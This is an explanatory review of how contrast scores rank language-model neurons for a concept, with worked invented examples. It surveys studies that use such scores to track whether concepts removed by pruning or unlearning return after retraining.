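# Scoring neurons for a concept with affirmative and negative prompts, and using the scores to see whether removed concepts return

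## How the score is computed and what counts as a negative query

A contrast score measures how differently one neuron in a language model responds to two sets of prompts. Prompts in the first set affirm a concept, as "A robin is a bird" does for birds, and prompts in the second set negate the concept or leave it out. A neuron whose average output is much higher on the affirming prompts may be one of the places where the model represents the concept.

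Researchers can use such candidates to check whether a removed concept has returned. Developers sometimes try to remove a concept from a trained model, such as an artist's style or the steps for making a weapon, and later training can bring it back. A researcher who scores every neuron before the removal, after it, and again after further training might be able to see whether the concept has returned and in which neurons. How far the scores can be trusted depends on how the researcher computes them, especially on which prompts are in the second set.

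### Neurons, activations and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector in a series of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has two parts. The attention part carries information from one token to another. The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. It computes thousands of weighted sums of the numbers in the token's vector, passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds a weighted mix of the results back into the vector. Training adjusts these weights.

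In this section, a neuron is one of those MLP units, and its activation is the number it outputs on a given token of a given prompt. Papers differ in how they use both terms. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, seem to count each coordinate of a layer's output vector as a neuron, judging by how they number them. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) defines the activation as the output of the nonlinear function, while *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the sum that goes into it. Many newer models multiply two such sums together, and Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, define the activation as one coordinate of that product. Two studies can therefore report different activations for the same neuron on the same token and both be correct.

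"Concept" is a loose term that in practice means whatever the researcher's labels pick out. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) defines a concept as a property with a set of words that have it, and a "random concept" as all the other words in the corpus. In its general scheme, a method scores each neuron for the concept and returns a ranked list of neurons. For whole sentences, sets of prompts replace the sets of words. The model may not divide things into the same categories as the labels.

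Pruning removes neurons from a model by setting their weights to zero. Researchers usually prune the neurons with the highest scores for the concept. Ablation is temporary and leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers switch a neuron off while the model runs to see what the model can no longer do.

In unlearning, the developer trains the model further on examples of the unwanted knowledge or behaviour until the model stops producing it. This changes the weights somewhat but leaves all the neurons in place. Some researchers use the word unlearning more broadly. In *Forget-It-All*, Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) call their method for image generators unlearning, although it zeroes weights without any training, which makes it pruning in the sense above.

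Retraining is any training after the removal, and relearning is the return of the removed concept or ability during retraining. Relearning can be quick. Lo and colleagues pruned neurons for place names from small models and saw performance recover within a few passes through the training data.

### The contrast score

Write *a*ⱼ(*x*) for the activation of neuron *j* on prompt *x*. The contrast score of neuron *j* is then

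score(*j*) = mean of *a*ⱼ over the affirmative queries − mean of *a*ⱼ over the negative queries.

Here is the calculation for three neurons and four prompts. The activations are invented, and each comes from the last token, "bird".

| Prompt | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | 4.0 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| A sparrow is a bird | 3.6 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| A robin is not a bird | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
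| A sparrow is not a bird | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| **Affirmative mean** | 3.8 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
| **Negative mean** | 1.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| **Contrast score** | 2.6 | 3.0 | −3.2 |

Neuron B has the highest score, A's is slightly lower, and C's is far below zero. But B's activation can't separate affirmative prompts from negative ones, because it is higher on "A robin is not a bird" (6.0) than on "A sparrow is a bird" (5.0). Neuron A separates them cleanly, even though its score is lower.

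### Choices that change the result

A neuron outputs a number on every token, so researchers have to choose which tokens to use for the score. Many, including Yoon and colleagues, use the last token because that is where the model predicts the next word. The narrative study averages over all the tokens of a string. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) uses sentences that differ in a single word and averages over the tokens of that word.

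With negated prompts this choice matters more than it may seem to. Most current language models read from left to right, and a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird" are the same up to "is". Every neuron therefore has exactly the same activation on "robin" in both, and a contrast score read at "robin" is zero for every neuron in the model, whatever the model has learned about robins. A difference can appear only from "not" onwards. (In a model such as DistilBERT, which reads in both directions, "not" can affect the earlier tokens too.)

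Averaging a neuron's output over the whole prompt can also distort the contrast, because the negated prompt is longer. For example, a hypothetical neuron might output 4.0 on "bird" in both prompts and zero on every other word. If each word is one token, the neuron averages 0.80 over the five tokens of the affirmative prompt and 0.67 over the six tokens of the negated one, so the contrast of 0.13 comes entirely from the difference in length.

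In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, a study of negation in several languages, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) compared two positions, the first token of the negated verb and the last token of the sentence. They used the verb position to search among single features because it gave more consistent results in preliminary experiments, where they shifted the model's internal state in either direction and observed how the translation changed. In Chinese, however, the negating character sometimes merges with the verb into one token, so the affirmative and negative sentences are compared at two different tokens.

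The formula above keeps the sign of the difference, so neuron C, with a score of −3.2, ranks last. Lo and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between a neuron's mean activation for the concept and its mean for each other label. With only two labels, place names and everything else, this is a single absolute difference. By this rule, C would rank first for birds, although it barely activates when a prompt affirms that something is a bird. Lo and colleagues describe a highly ranked neuron as one that responds more strongly to the concept's words, but an absolute difference does not guarantee that.

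Neurons like C may still be worth examining, because a low output can affect what a model does. The nonlinear functions in many current models can return small negative values where older ones returned zero, and *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) shows that models use these values. When the researchers zeroed only the negative inputs to the nonlinear function in certain neurons, the models did sharply worse on grammar tests. To follow a concept through retraining, it therefore makes sense to keep the sign of each score and look at both ends of the list.

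Neurons also differ in scale. If one ranges from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 0.1, a raw difference favours the first. Dividing each score by the neuron's spread, such as the standard deviation of its activations over all the prompts, makes the scores comparable. The invented scores then become 1.98 for A, 1.20 for B and −2.00 for C, so A now ranks above B. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which studies image models, normalises mean activations for the same reason. It also warns that a high mean does not show specificity, since a neuron may fire strongly on many inputs.

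Deng and colleagues subtract the spread instead of dividing by it. They take the mean response to prompts with the concept, subtract both the mean and the standard deviation of the responses to prompts without it, and replace any negative result with zero. They score single connections between units, and their "response" combines a connection's weight with the signals passing through it. The same rule gives the invented neurons scores of 2.4, 1.0 and 0. Scale matters in practice when comparing a model before and after retraining. If training doubled all of neuron A's activations, its raw score would rise from 2.6 to 5.2, while the divided score would stay at 1.98.

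Finally, the score can be either the raw difference or a rank based on it. Lo and colleagues rank all the neurons in the model by their differences, divide the list into groups of 100, and give each group a value between 0 and 1 according to its position. They call this value concept saliency. The top 100 neurons get 1.0 regardless of the size of their differences.

*Psychological Concept Neurons* instead ranks the prompts for each neuron from highest to lowest activation and checks whether those about the concept come first. The measure is Average Precision. At each concept prompt in the ranking, the researchers calculate the share of prompts up to and including that one that are about the concept, then average those shares. Neuron A has both affirmative prompts at the top and gets 1.00. Neuron B has a negated prompt in second place and gets 0.83, and C gets 0.42.

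| Rule | A | B | C | Top neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed difference | 2.6 | 3.0 | −3.2 | B |
| Absolute difference | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | C |
| Signed difference divided by spread | 1.98 | 1.20 | −2.00 | A |
| Difference minus spread, floor at zero | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0 | A |
| Average Precision | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.42 | A |

With the same twelve numbers, then, any of the three neurons can be the leading "bird neuron".

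All these rules measure only how a neuron responds. Yoon and colleagues also estimate whether the response affects the model's answer. They multiply the change in a neuron's activation by a gradient, which estimates how much the model's preference between two answers would shift if that activation changed slightly. A neuron whose activation changes a lot but has no influence on the answer therefore scores near zero.

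### Three things called "negative"

The negative set can hold three kinds of prompt. The table gives an example of each for the concept of birds, alongside a matching affirmative prompt.

| Kind of negative | Affirmative prompt | Negative prompt | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated query | A robin is a bird | A robin is not a bird | Subject, the word "bird", all other words | The negation, the length, whether the sentence is true |
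| Absent-concept query | A robin is a bird | A hammer is a tool | Sentence pattern, length, truth, lack of a negation | The subject and the word "bird" |
| Question whose right answer is no | Is a robin a bird? | Is a trout a bird? | The word "bird", sentence pattern, length, lack of a negation | The subject and the right answer |

A neuron that only detected the word "bird" would score high in the second row and zero in the first and third. A neuron that responded only to "not" would have a nonzero score only in the first row.

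The negated query gives the most controlled comparison because the two prompts form a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one respect. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, built 648 such pairs from 162 questions and four templates, with prompts for the model to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In the robin example, though, negating the sentence also changes whether it is true. A researcher can balance that by adding pairs about trout, for which the negated sentence is true.

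Good minimal pairs are hard to make. English often needs an extra verb for a negation, so "Who influenced him?" becomes "Who did not influence him?", which adds two words. Yoon and colleagues therefore also rewrote the affirmative ("Who did influence him?"), so that only the negation differs. They constructed 126,756 pairs by rule, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". A language model then checked the pairs and rejected 21,708, about 17%. Most of those failed the requirement that the negation reverse the original statement as a whole. Of the failures on that requirement, 84% involved "never", which adds a meaning about time ("at no point") that the original lacked. Human annotators also had trouble judging this requirement, and three of them agreed unanimously on only 77% of a sample.

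An absent-concept query is easier to write but holds less constant. Deng and colleagues compare "a golf ball on the table" with "a table", which keeps the setting and drops the object. The word-based methods also use this contrast, since their negatives are all the words or inputs with another label. It suits a researcher who wants to find everything connected with a topic, including neurons that respond only to its vocabulary, but it cannot separate affirming that something is a bird from mentioning birds.

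The third kind causes the most confusion, because "Is a trout a bird?" contains no negation. A researcher who sorts prompts by wording would count it as affirmative, while one who sorts by answer would count it as negative, so their scores could differ in sign. A high score from such questions may also reflect the model's tendency to answer "yes".

Some designs make more than one comparison. The stereotype study gives each sentence a stereotypical word, an anti-stereotypical word and an unrelated word, so the researchers can compare a neuron's response to the anti-stereotypical word with its response to the unrelated one. A study of concept return could also use both kinds of negative and report a separate score for each.

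### What researchers have tested so far

Searches of preprints in October 2026 found no study that carries out the whole procedure of scoring neurons for a concept with affirmed and negated prompts, removing the concept, retraining the model, and scoring the neurons again. Such a study may exist outside preprints. Until one appears, the full method is a proposal, though researchers have tried its parts separately.

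The closest precedent is the work of Lo and colleagues, who scored neurons, pruned the model, retrained it and scored the neurons again. They compared tokens labelled as place names with tokens without that label in running text. Their negative examples are therefore tokens where the concept is absent, and they used no negated prompts.

Yoon and colleagues also scored neurons on affirmed and negated pairs, but they were looking for neurons that carry out negation. On prompts they hadn't used for the selection, they set the chosen neurons to the values those neurons have without the negation. This shifted the model's answers more than doing the same to randomly chosen neurons. They later trained the model to handle "not" better, but the main results for the trained model are about its answers. Nguyen and colleagues took the mean difference between negated and affirmed sentences for features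 that a second network had extracted from the model's vectors, and found features for negation itself. Anyone who uses the same subtraction to look for a concept such as birds may therefore find features for negation instead.

Evidence from grammar also suggests that neurons picked from minimal pairs contribute to the task the pairs test. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the researchers chose the top 1% of units using 500 pairs of sentences and tested the models on 500 others. Holding those units at an average value lowered performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units, so the margin was small in this version of the test.

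*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows how quickly a model can recover unlearned knowledge. After about 24 steps of training on texts similar in structure to the forgotten ones, a model had recovered almost all of it. The experiments measured this in the model's answers and did not score neurons. *CLUE* (2025) examines neurons again after unlearning and sorts them by whether they serve the material to forget, the material to keep, or both. The share of "forget neurons" rose significantly after unlearning, before anyone had tried to bring the knowledge back. A larger number of neurons tied to a concept therefore does not by itself prove that the model has relearned it.

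Suppose a developer prunes the bird neurons from a model and retrains the model, and a surviving neuron's contrast score for birds rises from 0.1 to 2.6. The score is computed correctly and the rise is real. What can the developer infer about whether the model has the concept of a bird again?

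## The view that activation contrasts find the neurons that carry a concept

Researchers who use contrast scores would take the rise from 0.1 to 2.6 as a sign that the surviving neuron now carries the concept of a bird. Their case is largely practical. A contrast needs only averages, so they can score every neuron in a small model within hours, without training a second model to interpret the first. They can also test the result directly by changing the activations of the top neurons. If those neurons carry the concept, the model's output should change in a matching way, and in several experiments it did.

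### Ranking neurons without a probe

The usual alternative is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label, such as past or present tense, from a model's activations. They take a neuron to be important for tense if the trained probe gives it a large weight. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that the probe's accuracy depends on both how good the chosen neurons are and how good the probe is.

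They separated the two by giving each type of probe the other type's ranking, as well as random and reversed rankings. They tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In roughly half of these, one type of probe did better with neurons in random or reversed order than the other type did with the neurons it ranked highest. One of the probes also tended to memorise which words went with which labels.

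Their own method, probeless ranking, leaves out the classifier. A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output vector.

1. For each label *z*, average the vectors of all the words with that label. The result, q(*z*), holds one mean activation per neuron.
2. For each pair of labels, subtract one mean vector from the other, drop the signs, and add up the results: r = Σ |q(*z*) − q(*z′*)| over all pairs.
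3. Sort the neurons by r, with the largest first.

This produces one ranking for a whole attribute, such as tense. Lo and colleagues rank neurons for a single concept, so their sum, described earlier, includes only the pairs that involve it:

r(*z*) = Σ |q(*z*) − q(*z′*)| over every other label *z′*.

The two versions can give quite different scores when there are more than two labels. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on words for birds, 4 on words for mammals and 0 on words for tools. Then r(bird) = |4 − 4| + |4 − 0| = 4, and r(mammal) is also 4, but r(tool) = |0 − 4| + |0 − 4| = 8. So the neuron scores highest for tools, the one category it doesn't respond to.

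With two labels, such as affirmative and negative, r is the absolute value of the contrast score, so it is the same for both labels. For neuron A in the earlier table, |3.8 − 1.2| and |1.2 − 3.8| are both 2.6. The rankings for "bird" and "not bird" are therefore identical. To find out which label activates a neuron more, a researcher has to compare the two means.

The method's speed is useful for following a concept through retraining, because the researcher has to score the neurons again at every saved stage. On average, Lo and colleagues needed about an hour on one graphics processor to fine-tune a model, find and prune the concept neurons, and retrain. With probes, the researcher would also have to train a new one at each stage, and a change in the ranking could then come from the new probe instead of the language model.

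To check whether leaving out the probe affected their results, Lo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict the concept labels, ranked the neurons by its weights, and repeated their analysis. The numbers changed by less than 1% and the overall trend stayed the same. This supports their choice of method, although the test was easy to pass. They pruned the top half of all neurons, and two rankings can agree on the top half but differ on the first ten. Both methods also look for neurons that separate the labels, so they could share the same mistakes. Antverg and Belinkov found that these two rankings usually overlapped more with each other than with the third one they tested.

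Comparing languages gives better evidence that the ranking reflects something about a concept. Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons for grammatical number (singular or plural) in Spanish and in French, and the two lists shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, whereas two random lists would share about 13. If the Spanish ranking reflected only accidents of the Spanish word list, it would be unlikely to match the French one so closely.

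### Scoring a neuron as a detector

A difference in means doesn't show how reliably a neuron separates the two sets of prompts. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, measured this by treating every unit in the model as a ready-made classifier. They tested units in the attention and MLP parts of each layer on 1,641 concepts, most of them meanings of everyday words.

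1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 sentences that contain the concept, and as many again within the same limits that don't.
2. Run each sentence through the model and record the unit's highest output on any token.
3. Sort the sentences by that output and calculate Average Precision, which is 1 if every sentence with the concept comes before every sentence without it.
4. Repeat this for every unit, and call those with high values experts.

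Taking a unit's highest output in each sentence avoids the dilution from averaging over a long sentence, though a longer sentence has more chances to produce a high value. The score depends only on how the sentences rank by this output, so doubling all of a unit's activations leaves the score unchanged. The score also has a direction, so a unit that activates less when the concept appears gets a low value.

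In RoBERTa-large, which has 221,184 such units, the median concept had seven units with an Average Precision of at least 0.95. A list that short would suit a researcher who wanted to monitor a few neurons. The results were weaker when the negative sentences used the same word with a different meaning. Suau and colleagues estimated that processing all the sentences with a small BERT model would take about six hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 13 seconds per concept.

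They also tried to show that expert units matter to a model's abilities. For each model, they counted the share of concepts with at least one very good expert, then compared that share with scores on standard language tests. On average, the share accounted for 83% of the variation in test scores between models. But each comparison used only four or five models, and the researchers chose the cut-off for "very good" that made the correlation strongest. They found that different groups of tests gave similar cut-offs, which reduces the second concern a little.

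The third approach counts how often a unit responds, regardless of how strongly. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, mostly from the nineteenth century, and looked for units that responded to themes such as marriage, class and duty. Their units are not the model's own neurons but come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a layer's vector using a few active units out of a much larger set. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the autoencoder is meant to separate these. Most of its units are at zero on any given prompt, so it makes sense to count whether a unit fires.

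The firing-rate difference is

ΔP = P(fires | concept present) − P(fires | concept absent).

If a unit fires on 30 of 40 prompts about marriage and on 50 of 500 other prompts, ΔP is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65.

Mahran and Simbeck used 665 short prompts and 11 concepts. They kept only units that fired on between 5 and 150 prompts, with an activation above 5.0, and then discarded any pairing of a unit with a concept for which ΔP was zero or negative. They ranked the remaining pairings by Average Precision, so they used ΔP only to check the direction of the response. The best detector, for male characters, reached 0.74, but the average in each layer was between 0.22 and 0.27. Some of the overlap between concepts was built into the prompts, since "His wife" counts as an example of marriage, of male and of female. Mahran and Simbeck did not change any of the units to see what happened to the model's text,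 so their results show which units correlate with which labels, but not that the units affect what the model writes.

The three scores can disagree completely. The activations below are invented. The negative prompts leave out the concept, as they do in all three studies. A neuron "fires" if its activation is above 1.0.

| Prompt | Neuron D | Neuron E | Neuron F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robin is a bird | 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
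| A sparrow is a bird | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| An eagle is a bird | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| A penguin is a bird | 12.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| An aeroplane is a vehicle | 0.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| A hammer is a tool | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| A carrot is a vegetable | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| A violin is an instrument | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| **Probeless score** | **2.8** | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| **Average Precision** | 0.67 | **1.00** | 0.68 |
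| **Firing-rate difference** | 0.25 | 0.00 | **0.75** |

Probeless ranking puts D first because of a single huge response to penguins. Average Precision puts E first because E responds slightly more to each of the four bird sentences than to any other sentence. E scores zero on firing rate because it fires on everything. F scores best on firing rate, but it responds more to the aeroplane than to any of the birds, so it might be a neuron for wings.

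The most useful neuron depends on the researcher's goal. Neuron E would be the best one to read for telling whether a prompt mentions birds, but when pruning, removing neuron D might do more damage to the model's handling of penguins. If a concept spreads over many neurons after retraining, with a small, steady response in each, Average Precision could detect this while the probeless score has hardly changed.

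### Changing the chosen neurons

All three scores are correlations, so the stronger evidence comes from interventions. Antverg and Belinkov changed the top neurons in one layer and looked at which word the model then produced. They wanted to change only the targeted property. If they intervened on tense, "makes" should become "made", while "make" or "prepared" would count as a failure.

In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers tested, had no effect on the output. When errors appeared, they were mostly common words or stray punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons first worked better than starting from the top, which weakens the case for using activation contrasts to choose which neurons to prune.

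Shifting the neurons worked much better than zeroing them. For a word with label *z*, the researchers added a multiple of q(*z′*) − q(*z*) to the chosen neurons, which moves each one from its usual value for *z* towards its usual value for *z′*. The multiple was 8 for the top neuron and fell to zero for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons gave the right word in the wrong gender in 37% of cases, while zeroing the same neurons never did. The ranking also mattered, since shifting the lowest-ranked neurons had no effect on the output.

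The main results compare the rankings on three attributes at three layers each. Probeless ranking needed fewer neurons than the linear probe's ranking in eight of the nine comparisons and the same number in the ninth. It produced a larger share of the intended changes in five of the nine. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that their method tends to pick neurons that the model uses rather than neurons that merely encode the information.

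Part of probeless ranking's advantage over the probes may come from the intervention itself, which moves each neuron by the difference between its two means. Probeless ranking selects the neurons for which that difference is largest, so its neurons are moved the most. The headline figure also leaves out other errors. In the Spanish example, the total error rate was 49%, so about 12% of the outputs were wrong in some other way, and the researchers acknowledge that the method also selects neurons that serve other attributes.

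Suau and colleagues tested their expert units by holding each one at its median output on sentences containing the concept while GPT-2 wrote text. They prompted the model with "Once upon a time" and switched on units for birds. With 40 units, the sample was about treasure and a horse. House sparrows appeared with 60 units and chicken-like wings with 80, and with 200 the text broke down into repetitions of "bird". Those 200 units are 0.048% of the 414,720 they analysed. The effect is striking, but the evidence for it is a few examples rather than a count over many generated texts.

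The most detailed recent test is *Psychological Concept Neurons*, which applies Average Precision to personality traits. The researchers took 60 short statements from a standard personality questionnaire, each belonging to one of five traits: Extraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness, Negative Emotionality and Open-Mindedness. They used the statements for one trait as positive examples and those for the other four as negative examples. The researchers scored each MLP unit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by its activation at the last token of the prompt.

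The top 1,000 units for each trait clustered in two bands, around layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19. Among the top 10% for each trait, any two traits shared far fewer units than chance would produce. This roughly fits the view that the units belong to particular concepts, although scoring each trait against the other four favours units that respond to only one trait.

The researchers then changed the top 30% of units and measured the effect in two ways. The first was a linear probe that read the trait from the model's internal state at layer 16. They started with statements that the probe had classified correctly. They raised the target trait's units to about the highest level those units reached on statements for that trait, and lowered the original trait's units to about the lowest level seen on statements for other traits.

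Raising the target units by itself moved the probe's answer towards the target and rarely to a third trait. Suppressing only the original trait's units mostly scattered the answers among the remaining traits. Doing both worked best, and for some traits the probe switched to the target more than 80% of the time.

The second measure was which of the five labels the model chose when prompted to name the trait that a statement described. The answer was a single word, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would write in a more extraverted way. Even so, the effect was weaker. The shift was roughly 50% at best and depended heavily on the trait.

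| Trait | Effect on the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | Easiest to produce, with relatively few shifts to other traits |
| Agreeableness, Negative Emotionality | Possible to produce, but about as many answers moved to other traits, often Extraversion |
| Conscientiousness, Open-Mindedness | Small |

The gap between the two measures is wider than 80% against 50%, because the researchers changed units only in layer 16 for the probe but throughout the model for the answers. When they changed only layer 16 for the answers too, the success rate fell to nearly zero. Layer 16 could therefore appear to hold a different trait while the model still gave its original answer.

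The study supports the claim that high-scoring units contribute to how the model represents a concept. Boosting the units for a given trait shifted the probe's output towards that trait in particular, which general damage to the model wouldn't do. The study is weaker evidence that the scores locate a small set of responsible neurons. Thirty percent of a model is a very large share compared with the 0.048% that filled GPT-2's text with birds. The researchers also chose and tested the units on the same 60 statements, and they set the units to levels taken from the target trait's own examples, so a probe would be expected to classify the resulting state as that trait.

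### Using a contrast to decide what to remove

Deng and colleagues used a contrast to choose what to delete from an image generator. Their model, Stable Diffusion, turns random noise into a picture over 50 steps, guided by a text prompt. At each step, they measure each connection's response by multiplying the size of its weight, the strength of the signal entering it, and how closely that signal matches the pattern of the unit's output. The last factor lowers the response of connections that carry a strong signal with little bearing on the output.

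As described earlier, the score is the mean response to prompts with the concept, minus the mean response to prompts without it, minus the standard deviation of the responses without it. Negative scores are set to zero. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the scores of connections that vary a lot when the concept is absent. The three invented neurons above score 2.48 (D), 0.39 (E) and 0.06 (F). F's mean response is 1.1 points higher with a bird than without one, but the subtraction removes almost all of that difference because F fired on the aeroplane. D loses very little because it is quiet whenever the prompt has no bird. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore penalises stray responses to other things, but it does not penalise a neuron for responding to only one kind of bird.

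Deng and colleagues say that the connections that pass the filter have a statistically significant increase, but this claim is too strong because the formula includes no significance test. The filter's strictness depends on the number of samples. The general description of the method specifies 50 samples, while the experiments used 10. If responses follow a bell curve, a connection unrelated to the concept has about a 3% chance of passing with 10 samples in each set, and almost none with 50. In a network with millions of connections, a 3% rate produces many false positives. The later steps remove most of them because they keep only the highest scores.

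Those later steps work as follows.

1. Combine each connection's scores over the 50 steps, giving equal weight to its average score and to how often it was among the top few percent.
2. Keep a connection only if it ranks in roughly the top 1 to 3% both among those feeding the same unit and in the whole layer.
3. When removing several concepts at once, spare any connection selected for at least 60% of them (80% for artists' styles), on the assumption that it helps with making images in general.
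4. Set the weights of the remaining selected connections to zero.

The researchers removed ten kinds of object at once, including golf balls, churches and parachutes, and used an image classifier to check the pictures. The classifier recognised the requested object 90.34% of the time before the removal and 1.9% afterwards. Finding the connections for one concept took about 11 seconds, while some competing methods that retrain the model needed more than 20 hours.

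The removal also affected objects the researchers meant to keep. When they removed five of the objects and tried to keep the other five, recognition of the removed ones fell to 2.1%. Recognition of the others was 76.7%, compared with an average of about 94% in the original model. A contrast between "a golf ball on the table" and "a table" may find connections that also help to draw other things, and the fusion step leaves in place only those that most of the target concepts share.

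The filter's contribution is unclear. Deng and colleagues repeated the ten-object test with different numbers of samples, and recognition was 2.7% with one sample and 1.9% with 10 or 20. A single sample has no spread, so the filter presumably did nothing in the one-sample test, yet the removal worked almost as well.

The location of the removed connections made a far bigger difference. Zeroing weights in the second half of each MLP reduced recognition to 1.9%, while applying the same procedure to the self-attention weights left it at about 80%. The same scoring and selection had picked out connections in both places, but only those in the MLPs turned out to be necessary for drawing the objects, and a researcher could not have told this from the scores alone.

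The model also seems to have kept enough of the removed concepts in other connections for an attacker to recover them, even without further training. In a separate test, the researchers used an attack that has full access to a model's internals and tries to bring erased concepts back. The attack scored 61.7 against their method, where a lower score means the method resisted better. The five other methods they compared did worse, and the weakest got 97.9.

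## The view that removed concepts move to other neurons

A pruned model can also recover a concept through retraining, which can change the surviving neurons. Lo and colleagues hold that the concept then reappears in neurons that did not carry it strongly before. They say that the model recovers quickly, and that the concept moves to earlier layers and tends to settle in neurons that already responded to related words. The main evidence is their 2024 experiment on three small models from 2019.

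### How the experiment worked

The models were DistilBERT (66 million parameters, or adjustable weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters, but that version has 48 layers. The paper's results cover 12 layers, which matches the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters.

The task was named entity recognition, in which a model finds the names in a text and labels each one as a person, location, organisation or miscellaneous. The English training set has 14,987 sentences and 7,140 location names.

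1. Train each model on the task for three epochs, which are full passes through the training data.
2. Run the model on up to 5,000 lines of sentences from a second dataset, in which each token carries a concept label. Rank every neuron by the difference between its mean activation on location names and its mean on all other tokens, ignoring the sign.
3. Prune the top half of the ranking.
4. Train the model on the original task again for eight epochs, with the same settings as before.
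5. Rank the neurons again during the retraining, and list the words to which each one responds most.

A neuron here is one coordinate of a layer's output vector. DistilBERT has 768 neurons in each of its six layers. It has another 768 in the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and Lo and colleagues number the embeddings as layer 0. That makes 5,376 neurons, and they pruned about half of them, or about 2,688.

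The retraining data included the labels for location names, so the experiment tests whether a damaged model can relearn a concept when it is trained on that concept directly. The results don't show whether or how quickly the concept would return after a developer pruned it and retrained the model on unrelated text.

### Saliency and similarity

Lo and colleagues use concept saliency, the rank-based score described earlier, to locate the concept. With 5,376 neurons there are 54 groups, so moving up one group of 100 raises a neuron's saliency by about 0.02. They count a neuron as salient if it scores above 0.5. In the unpruned model, these are the neurons in the top half of the ranking, which they then prune.

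Lo and colleagues checked the saliency score by reading the words that six neurons responded to most. For a neuron that scored 0.810, these were "Lithuanian", "Australian", "Gothic", "Malaysian" and "Doctor". For another, with the maximum score of 1.000, they were "Outback", "Burger", "Fords", "Alignment" and "Universe". The researchers describe the highest-scoring neurons as clearly related to location, but the second list hardly supports this.

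Their other measure, concept similarity, compares what a neuron responds to after retraining with what it responded to in the original model.

1. Take the neuron's five top tokens in the original model. These are the tokens that account for most of the variance in its activations.
2. Do the same for the retrained model.
3. Convert each token into a vector with Word2Vec, an older system that gives words with similar uses similar vectors.
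4. Average the five vectors in each set, which gives *w* for the original model and *w′* for the retrained one.
5. Calculate the cosine of the angle between the averages:

similarity = (*w* · *w′*) / (|*w*| |*w′*|)

The result is 1 if the averages point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Lo and colleagues treat a result above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

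That threshold is lower than it looks, because averaging cancels out much of what is particular to each word. Suppose the ten word vectors have the same length, and the cosine between any two of them is *c*. The cosine between the two averages of five is then

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/5),

which reaches 0.5 when *c* is only about 0.17. Two sets of words that are weakly alike can therefore pass. Word2Vec also gives each word a single vector whatever the sentence, so it can't tell Washington the city from Washington the president, although a neuron in DistilBERT might respond to only one of them.

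### How quickly the models recovered

Lo and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of the names the model marked that were right) with recall (the share of the real names it found). The figures for all names are averages over three runs, and the figures for location names come from a single run.

| Stage | DistilBERT, all names | DistilBERT, location names | DistilGPT2, all names |
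|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.959 | 0.434 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.385 |
| Retrained, 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.941 | 0.454 |
| Retrained, 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.472 |
| Retrained, 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.495 |
| Retrained, 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.955 | 0.507 |

DistilBERT lost almost all of its ability to recognize names after pruning and regained most of it within two epochs of retraining. F1 fell by 96% for all names and by 95% for location names, so the pruning had broken the model's handling of names in general. During retraining, the model recovered at the task as a whole, not at locations specifically.

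The DistilGPT2 results are weaker evidence about recovery because pruning lowered the model's F1 by only 11%. After eight epochs of retraining, F1 was 17% higher than before pruning. Lo and colleagues suggest that pruning and retraining might improve a model. A simpler explanation is the extra training, since the original model had three epochs on the task and the retrained one had eleven in total. They also pruned a model at random for comparison, but training an unpruned model for eight more epochs would have settled this question.

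An appendix gives separate figures for one DistilGPT2 run, but they are unusable because the recall and F1 columns are identical to those in a DistilBERT table, apparently through a copying error. The DistilGPT2 table lists an F1 of 0.936 where its precision of 0.392 and recall of 0.940 would give 0.553. The paper gives no F1 figures for GPT-2.

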